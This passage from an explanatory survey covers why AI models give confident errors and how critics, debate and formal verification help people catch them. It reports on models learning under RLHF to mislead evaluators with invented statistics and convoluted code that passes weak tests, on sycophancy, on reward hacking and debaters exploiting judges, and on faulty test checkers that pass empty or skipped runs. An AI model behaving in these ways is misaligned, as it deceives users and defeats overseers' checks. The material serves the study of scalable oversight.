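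A test score affects a model only when developers use it to choose between versions of the model, or when they reward the model in training by the same right-or-wrong marking. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores under the usual rules. They didn't train models under different rules, and how much of models' guessing comes from the usual ones is still unknown.

### How often models decline to answer

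Early chatbots declined to answer less often as developers improved them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included adding numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions about geography and science. The researchers classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

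Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have avoided the question. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. They also needed to check answers to easy questions, because GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still failed some very simple ones.

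The early models were not necessarily more honest about their limits. The avoidant category included text that simply failed to answer the question, and models not trained to follow instructions presumably produced a lot of it. But a reader can dismiss a rambling non-answer at a glance, so replacing it with a plausible wrong answer made checking harder.

Models from 2025 differ widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

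In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the same researchers gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four larger models. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they conflict. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

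| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It would not catch errors that a model repeats every time. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

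Declining to answer can lower a model's accuracy, as Claude's results show. When the instructions told Claude always to give its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If the extra right answers all came from questions it had previously declined, it guessed right on about a quarter of those.

The researchers recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess on an exam and decline to answer when errors have serious consequences. All four models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. Under a rule equivalent to a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Without the safeguard, each model scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right.

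More recent results depend heavily on the questions. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten, so more than a third of its answers were wrong.

Models can do much better when the question refers to something that doesn't exist and the instructions let them decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA". The models made up answers for between 0.5% and 92% of the names. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" 97.5% of the time, yet it declined only 7% of the questions on SimpleQA, where it got 44% wrong. Recognising that a name is unfamiliar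 may be easier than recognising that a half-remembered date is wrong, and the explicit "NA" option probably helped too.

### An experiment in training on approval

A second possible cause of confident wrong answers is training on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it makes wrong answers harder to catch. They distinguish three kinds of reward:

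- The oracle reward records whether an answer is actually correct.
- The human reward records whether a person with limited time accepts it.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person's verdict, such as a reward model's score.

If persuasive arguments raise both the training reward and the human reward, a model can learn to write them without getting more answers right.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The texts came from the QuALITY collection and averaged about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one had learned from votes on ChatBotArena, a public website where users compare chatbots.

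In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. A pilot study had found that people check such programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

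Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then checked the answers about the texts. They had the full text but only three minutes per question, although a text of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped recruits who did badly in a trial round, and they paid more for correct verdicts. They counted an answer as accepted if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

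| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people accepted more of them. To compare false acceptance fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate at which people accepted these wrong answers rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points in the two question-answering settings and by 18.3 in programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

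Evaluators used the full three minutes on the texts both before and after the model's training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible people can't account for the result either.

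Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One answer about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that these showed the answer was correct. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could spot its error more easily.

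As a control, the researchers trained the models on actual correctness and had people check 160 of the questions. More answers were right, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. During RLHF, both reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument but not the text, so they could not check the argument against it.

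The model in training saw only the start of each text, because the code limited its input to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut texts with the originals, and it rated 86 to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised one. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

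The original paper calls this a standard RLHF process. A table in its appendix omits the text from the reward model's inputs, but also from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the full text to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

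Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their repair doesn't show that people would have caught more errors. After their training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and those may have been more convincing than before. They also repaired only one of the three settings. In programming, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators, but they didn't rerun that training to check.

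A further test makes the cause less clear. When the researchers cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, the pattern they had defined as exploiting the reward. The new model or the new instructions must therefore explain part of the difference, although the researchers' summary attributes the original result entirely to the missing text.

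That definition also leaves out part of the original concern. Wen and colleagues mainly found that people accepted more answers while accuracy hardly changed. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still learn to argue more convincingly, and only a new human study could rule that out.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, so a reward model without the text imitates flawed human supervision. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or given it examples of deception. They also described the study as a model organism, a setup built to produce a problem so that researchers can study it.

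The reply is somewhat persuasive for the reward model, since human raters often judge answers they can't fully check. But the human evaluators could at least look up passages in the text. In the earlier debate experiments the researchers cite as a precedent, judges without the text had other help, such as a tool that showed which quotations were genuine. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding most of the text from the model in training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read it.

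Together, the two works support the claim that training can make a model's errors more convincing to people if the model often can't find the right answer and its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same kind of reward improved accuracy when both models had access to the text. Neither work shows how often ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to catch, and the increases of about 24 points are not estimates of its usual effect.

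The critique affects the programming result less, because running a program on two tests doesn't require the missing information. But the reward in that experiment imitated a checker who runs two easy tests, so the result mainly shows what happens when training rewards passing a weak check. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, find similar weaknesses in other studies of deception and sycophancy. They argue that many such studies need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to make decisions about releasing or regulating models.

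### Agreement and user ratings

People can also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate, may help explain why models abandon right answers when a user objects. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that evaluators sometimes approve sycophantic but flawed answers and that training a model to be helpful can make it more sycophantic. As Wen and colleagues point out, the models in that study's human experiments were instructed to deceive people, so those experiments don't show how often sycophancy misleads people without such instructions.

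Ratings from ordinary users can have similar effects. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model learned to write longer but worse answers. Chandna and colleagues distinguish such user feedback from paid annotators' ratings, and accept that training on user feedback has led deployed products to mislead people.

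In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The account also describes flattery and agreement but doesn't measure factual errors. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

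## Whether AI critics and debate help people find errors

If the people who rate answers caught more errors, training on their approval would reward convincing mistakes less often. But raters increasingly have to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work "scalable oversight". Many proposals have AI do part of the checking while a person makes the final decision.

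A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists suspected faults for a person to consider. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a human judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. A simpler version shows the person one explanation of why a claim is true and another of why it is false. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

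### Explanations for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another with statements based on Wikipedia. The first of five groups had no help, and the second had ten Wikipedia passages from a search system. The third read ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth read that explanation along with the passages. The fifth read two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

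People with the explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those with the passages and 59% for those without help. They spent one minute per claim, while people with the passages spent two and a half. But the accuracy of people with the explanation differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong.

| Help | People's accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
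|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing both sides fixed this, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT got right, which were more than three times as common as those it got wrong. Overall accuracy with both sides therefore comes to about 69%, lower than with a single explanation.

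People who read both sides mostly chose the side with the better argument. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, when he actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT's explanation supporting the claim repeated the wrong rank, and some people believed it. In other cases both explanations reached the same conclusion, which revealed the answer. People who read only one explanation and recognized that it was wrong had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. More capable models probably give readers fewer such clues.

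### A critic for program code

Critics had shown promise on easier material. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques (cited in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *FindTheFlaws*). OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a critic for computer programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT quotes a piece of a program and comments on what is wrong with it. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only from a certain directory. The function checked whether a file's path started with the directory's name, and CriticGPT pointed out that another directory whose name began the same way would also pass the check.

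To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe the bugs, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. Inserting bugs addressed the main weakness of RLHF, because each rater knew of at least one real error and could see whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers working without help, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT's critiques included non-existent bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance,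 but they didn't know which setting would be best for training.

Some programmers edited CriticGPT's draft comments instead of writing critiques alone. Their critiques were much more complete than those people wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's. The programmers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false alarms and probably overlooked many of the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

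The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. CriticGPT may have picked out the worse answers, or its critiques may have persuaded raters that small faults were serious, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the improved ratings lead to a better model, and they warn that a critic could give many raters the same new bias.

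### Debate before human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so judges knew which ones to trust.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims, citing reference sources. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. They chose people so that about half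 started with a false belief about the topic.

| Accuracy of human judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, without help → with help | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before → after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before → after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better in all three experiments, but the size of its advantage varied widely, and some results were more certain than others. Khan and colleagues, whose result is the clearest, also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were.

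A likely reason is that the story contained better quotations for the right answer, and a skilled debater could find them. In a consultancy on the wrong answer, nobody presents those quotations unless the judge asks for them. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked weak quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Unlike these questions about a story, few real questions can be settled by a single text.

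In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate mainly protected people from being talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was under five points and could be due to chance. Debate also improved calibration, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

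Carro and colleagues' main result is less secure than it looks. They divided 507 participants among five experiments, and each person judged only once. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the main debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Because the group started below 50%, judges who guessed both times would also have raised its score. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

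Combining judges' votes seems to help more than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges and took a majority vote, accuracy went from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. In another condition, judges talked with each other for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%.

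The same debates did not consistently help models. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be chance), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Automated debate can therefore do worse than asking the judge model directly.

### Whether help beats copying the model

Consultants in these experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time because the researchers assign them a side. In ordinary use, a model picks the answer it considers right, and people know that it usually is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that an oversight method should be shown to work under those ordinary conditions. They want it compared with open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer, and with the simplest strategy, accepting whatever the model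 answers.

In an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues looked at the transcripts, they found that on the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

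People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows a fifth of the answers, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, without anyone detecting an error. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy adds less than half a percentage point. The transcripts show that a good team score is weak evidence of good checking, but they don't prove that people worked this way, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

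Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). The model's own answer was right 75% of the time.

In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, talked with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both options before the conversation. People were right 55% of the time on their own. After the conversation, they were right 69% of the time without the two-sided arguments and 73% with them, both below the model's 75%. The arguments made no significant difference overall. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did improve accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, as showing both sides had in Si and colleagues' study. This time, accuracy on the other questions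 did not clearly fall.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model was originally wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information from different replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

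The second experiment gave people web access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. For example, the list for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral included looking up the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

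The list didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer was useless, but there is no sign that 20 minutes of checking improved on it.

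Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant, who had followed the list and accepted a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The list was partly at fault. Experts who reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the truth.

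Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Some of the rise would be reasonable, though. If a hypothetical search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one, a person who is 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should become 81% confident. The experiment can't show how much of the increase was bias, because it had no large group that did the same research before seeing the answer. Either way, people who check answers to difficult questions in good faith can become more confident in a wrong one.

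*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, cautions that these null results concern two simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

Rahman and colleagues' figures show how demanding this comparison is. By their counts, judges in consultancies ended up accepting 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. Suppose they kept doing so with an adviser that picked its own side and was right a fraction q of the time. Their accuracy would be

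0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

which equals debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. Copying the adviser would then also score 70%. So with a model that is right more often than that, these judges would have done better with a single adviser than with the debate, and better still by copying it. In Si and colleagues' study too, copying ChatGPT would have scored 78%, at least as high as any group. Carro and colleagues' questions make the contrast starker, because five of the commercial models they tested as judges answered 85 to 93% of them correctly without any debate, while people who read a debate reached 57.6%.

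This standard suits someone who wants the right answer from an honest but fallible model. It is less suitable for training or for supervising a model that might deceive. A person who accepts every answer provides no training signal, but a judge who picks the better-supported side 70% of the time rewards right answers more than wrong ones. Recent work on training with debate gives this some support. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In another study, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

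### Whether a critic names the real error

Most of these experiments count only the final verdict, so a judge can score well by rejecting flawed work for the wrong reason, as verifiers did on the competition proofs. Researchers need solutions in which experts have marked the errors to measure how often this happens. *FindTheFlaws* provides five such collections, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some questions on law and surgery.

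The later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The next table shows the best results. F1 here combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

| Material to check | Best model, verdict (F1) | Best model names the marked error | Human experts name it |
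|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| The same, when the argument reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason | Not applicable | 40% | 26% |

The last row matters most for AI critics because it covers cases such as a critique that correctly calls a program faulty but blames the wrong line. A correct verdict makes a bad explanation harder to notice. The best model explained what was wrong with such an argument only 40% of the time, and experienced programmers did so 26% of the time. The programmers often disagreed with one another about these arguments, so some of the apparent failures may be reasonable alternative readings.

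Seeing a correct answer helped here too. In the science collection, o3 located the first error in 79% of flawed solutions when it also received a correct one, compared with 69% for the best model without one. The tests used models as critics and didn't measure whether people make better decisions after reading an accurate critique, but researchers could use the marked errors to find out.

### When help leaves people no better placed

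An argument helps a person decide only if it is more likely to persuade when it is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A model that was allowed to lie argued either for or against the theory. It could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. But arguments against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the arguments for it.

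The correction worked because it added information the first conversation had left out. Debate is meant to do this every time, and it worked best when judges could verify part of what they read. Khan and colleagues' judges had quotations they could trust, and the programmers who worked with CriticGPT could run the code. Carro and colleagues' judges had only the arguments, and their improvement was much less certain. The experiments also used different questions and people, so this comparison suggests but doesn't show that verified evidence helps.

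The helper also has to know something the person doesn't. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters can be better on average and still be no better on the questions the generator gets wrong, because a critic often makes the same mistakes as the generator.

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a critic objects to 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Of 1,000 answers, the critic raises no objection to 720 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so an answer without an objection is 92% likely to be right. If the critic shares so many of the generator's errors that it objects to only 10% of the wrong answers too, that figure is 80%, the same as without a critic. A person reassured by "no problems found" is then worse off than without the critic, because an error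 is just as likely but they feel less need to look for one.

Debate avoids this silence by assigning a model to argue each side, but shared errors can still weaken the case for the right answer. In all three experiments with human judges, both debaters were copies of the same model. If that model has learned a false fact, the copy defending the right answer may not know the evidence for it, so the judge will hear only a weak challenge to a confident mistake.

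## Checks that do not rest on a reader's impression

Critics, debaters and human judges can all miss the same error, because they all rely on what they know and on how the answer reads. Running a program, searching a law report for a quotation or repeating a calculation gives the same result no matter how fluent the answer is. But each check settles only a narrow question, and somebody has to make sure it is the right question.

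### Running, looking up and recomputing

Running tests on a program shows whether it gives the expected output for those inputs. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the expected outputs may not be what the user wanted. This is how a faulty program in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed all of its evaluator's tests.

The software that reports the results can also be faulty. *VerifierBench* audited the published checks for 267 tasks from tests of AI agents, and dropped 45 because their checks were wrong. In 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passes. One check passed a web page if it triggered no alert, so the page would also pass if the browser failed to start. Another fault gave full credit to an empty test report, which let a submission that changed nothing pass.

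Looking up a source can show whether a passage exists and says what the answer claims. It would have exposed the invented quotations in *Noland*. It can't show whether the source is right, or whether the writer left out sources that disagree.

Recomputing catches slips in a calculation but, as Yin (2026) notes in *Grading the Graders*, it confirms only the computation, not the answer. A calculator would have given −6 for the triangle formula and revealed GPT-4's wrong sign. But if GPT-4 had copied a corner's coordinates wrongly, the calculator would have given the same wrong area.

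Putting a solution back into an equation also can't reveal that other solutions are missing, because it tests only the values the model proposed. If a model gives 2 as the solution of x² = 2x, substitution gives 4 = 4 and the answer passes, even though 0 is also a solution. A system that Yin built accepted 2 in this way for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. A program can catch such omissions by solving the equation and comparing its full set of solutions with the model's.

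That remedy works only where a program can find every solution, and no program can list everything a legal brief or a diagnosis should consider. Yin concludes that fact-checking can at best confirm the claims an answer makes, and can't show that the answer is complete.

### A sound verifier with the wrong question

Yin's system shows how a reliable verifier can fail when the model under test decides what to check. A language model split each mathematics problem into parts and solved them, an algebra program checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The verifier gave the right verdict in all 42 calibration cases. Yet on a set of 20 problems, the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time.

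Yin traces the failures to what the verifier received. Sometimes the model split the problem wrongly, so the verifier confirmed correct solutions to the wrong subproblems. Sometimes the parts were right, but the model changed the answer when combining them, and the verifier never saw the combined answer. In other cases the model itself stated the condition to check. A model that misreads "at least 3" as "more than 3", for example, can pass the misreading to the verifier, which will then confirm an answer to the wrong question.

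The scores are weak evidence about verification in general. Yin worked alone, used models from one family and wrote the calibration cases. The model could already solve all 20 problems, so no verifier could have raised its score. The explanation doesn't depend on the scores, though, because even a perfect verifier can't correct a question it never receives. A safer design gives the verifier the original problem and the final answer directly. In Yin's system, a check on the final answer caught one of the model's changes, a range from −1 to 1 that should have been 0 to 1.

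### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

In a formal proof, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a language strict enough for a program to check. Lean is the best-known system for this. Its kernel, a small checking program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is.

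In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's software. The software arranged the intermediate theorems in a tree and tracked their dependencies, so that agents could work on many at once. According to Anthropic's technical report, a final pass rechecked all 29,511 theorems used to prove the last one.

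Reading the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one line per second without a break would take about 150 days. Nobody has to read it, because Lean checks each step. A reader needs to check only that the final statement matches the theorem, which is easy because it involves just whole numbers, addition and powers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the result and said that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

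That condition matters because a proof can bring in extra assumptions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the same theorem that Lean also marked as correct. The security company had found a bug in a function that extracts a piece of a text. If the piece is at an impossibly distant position, the result is empty according to the function's definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

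The proof used an option that makes Lean accept the output of compiled code without checking it in the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and anyone who listed them for this one would have seen an extra axiom for the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days, but Trail of Bits argues that important proofs also need checking by independently written kernels.

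The statements of most advanced theorems are harder to check than Fermat's. In 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewers mainly compared the definitions and the theorem with the standard ones in the field.

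Douglas and colleagues report that the comparison showed a problem: the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean had correctly accepted the proof of the weaker theorem, but it took experts to notice that the theorem fell short of the announced result. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which proof checkers don't check.

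### When models write the checks

Tests and formal statements take time to write, so developers would like models to write them. *VerifierBench* measures how well 19 models do this. Each model received the instructions and working environment for 222 agent tasks, such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request, and wrote a program for each task to accept or reject any proposed solution. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the programs.

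The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The table shows six of the models, all using the same agent software.

| Model that wrote the checks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
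| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

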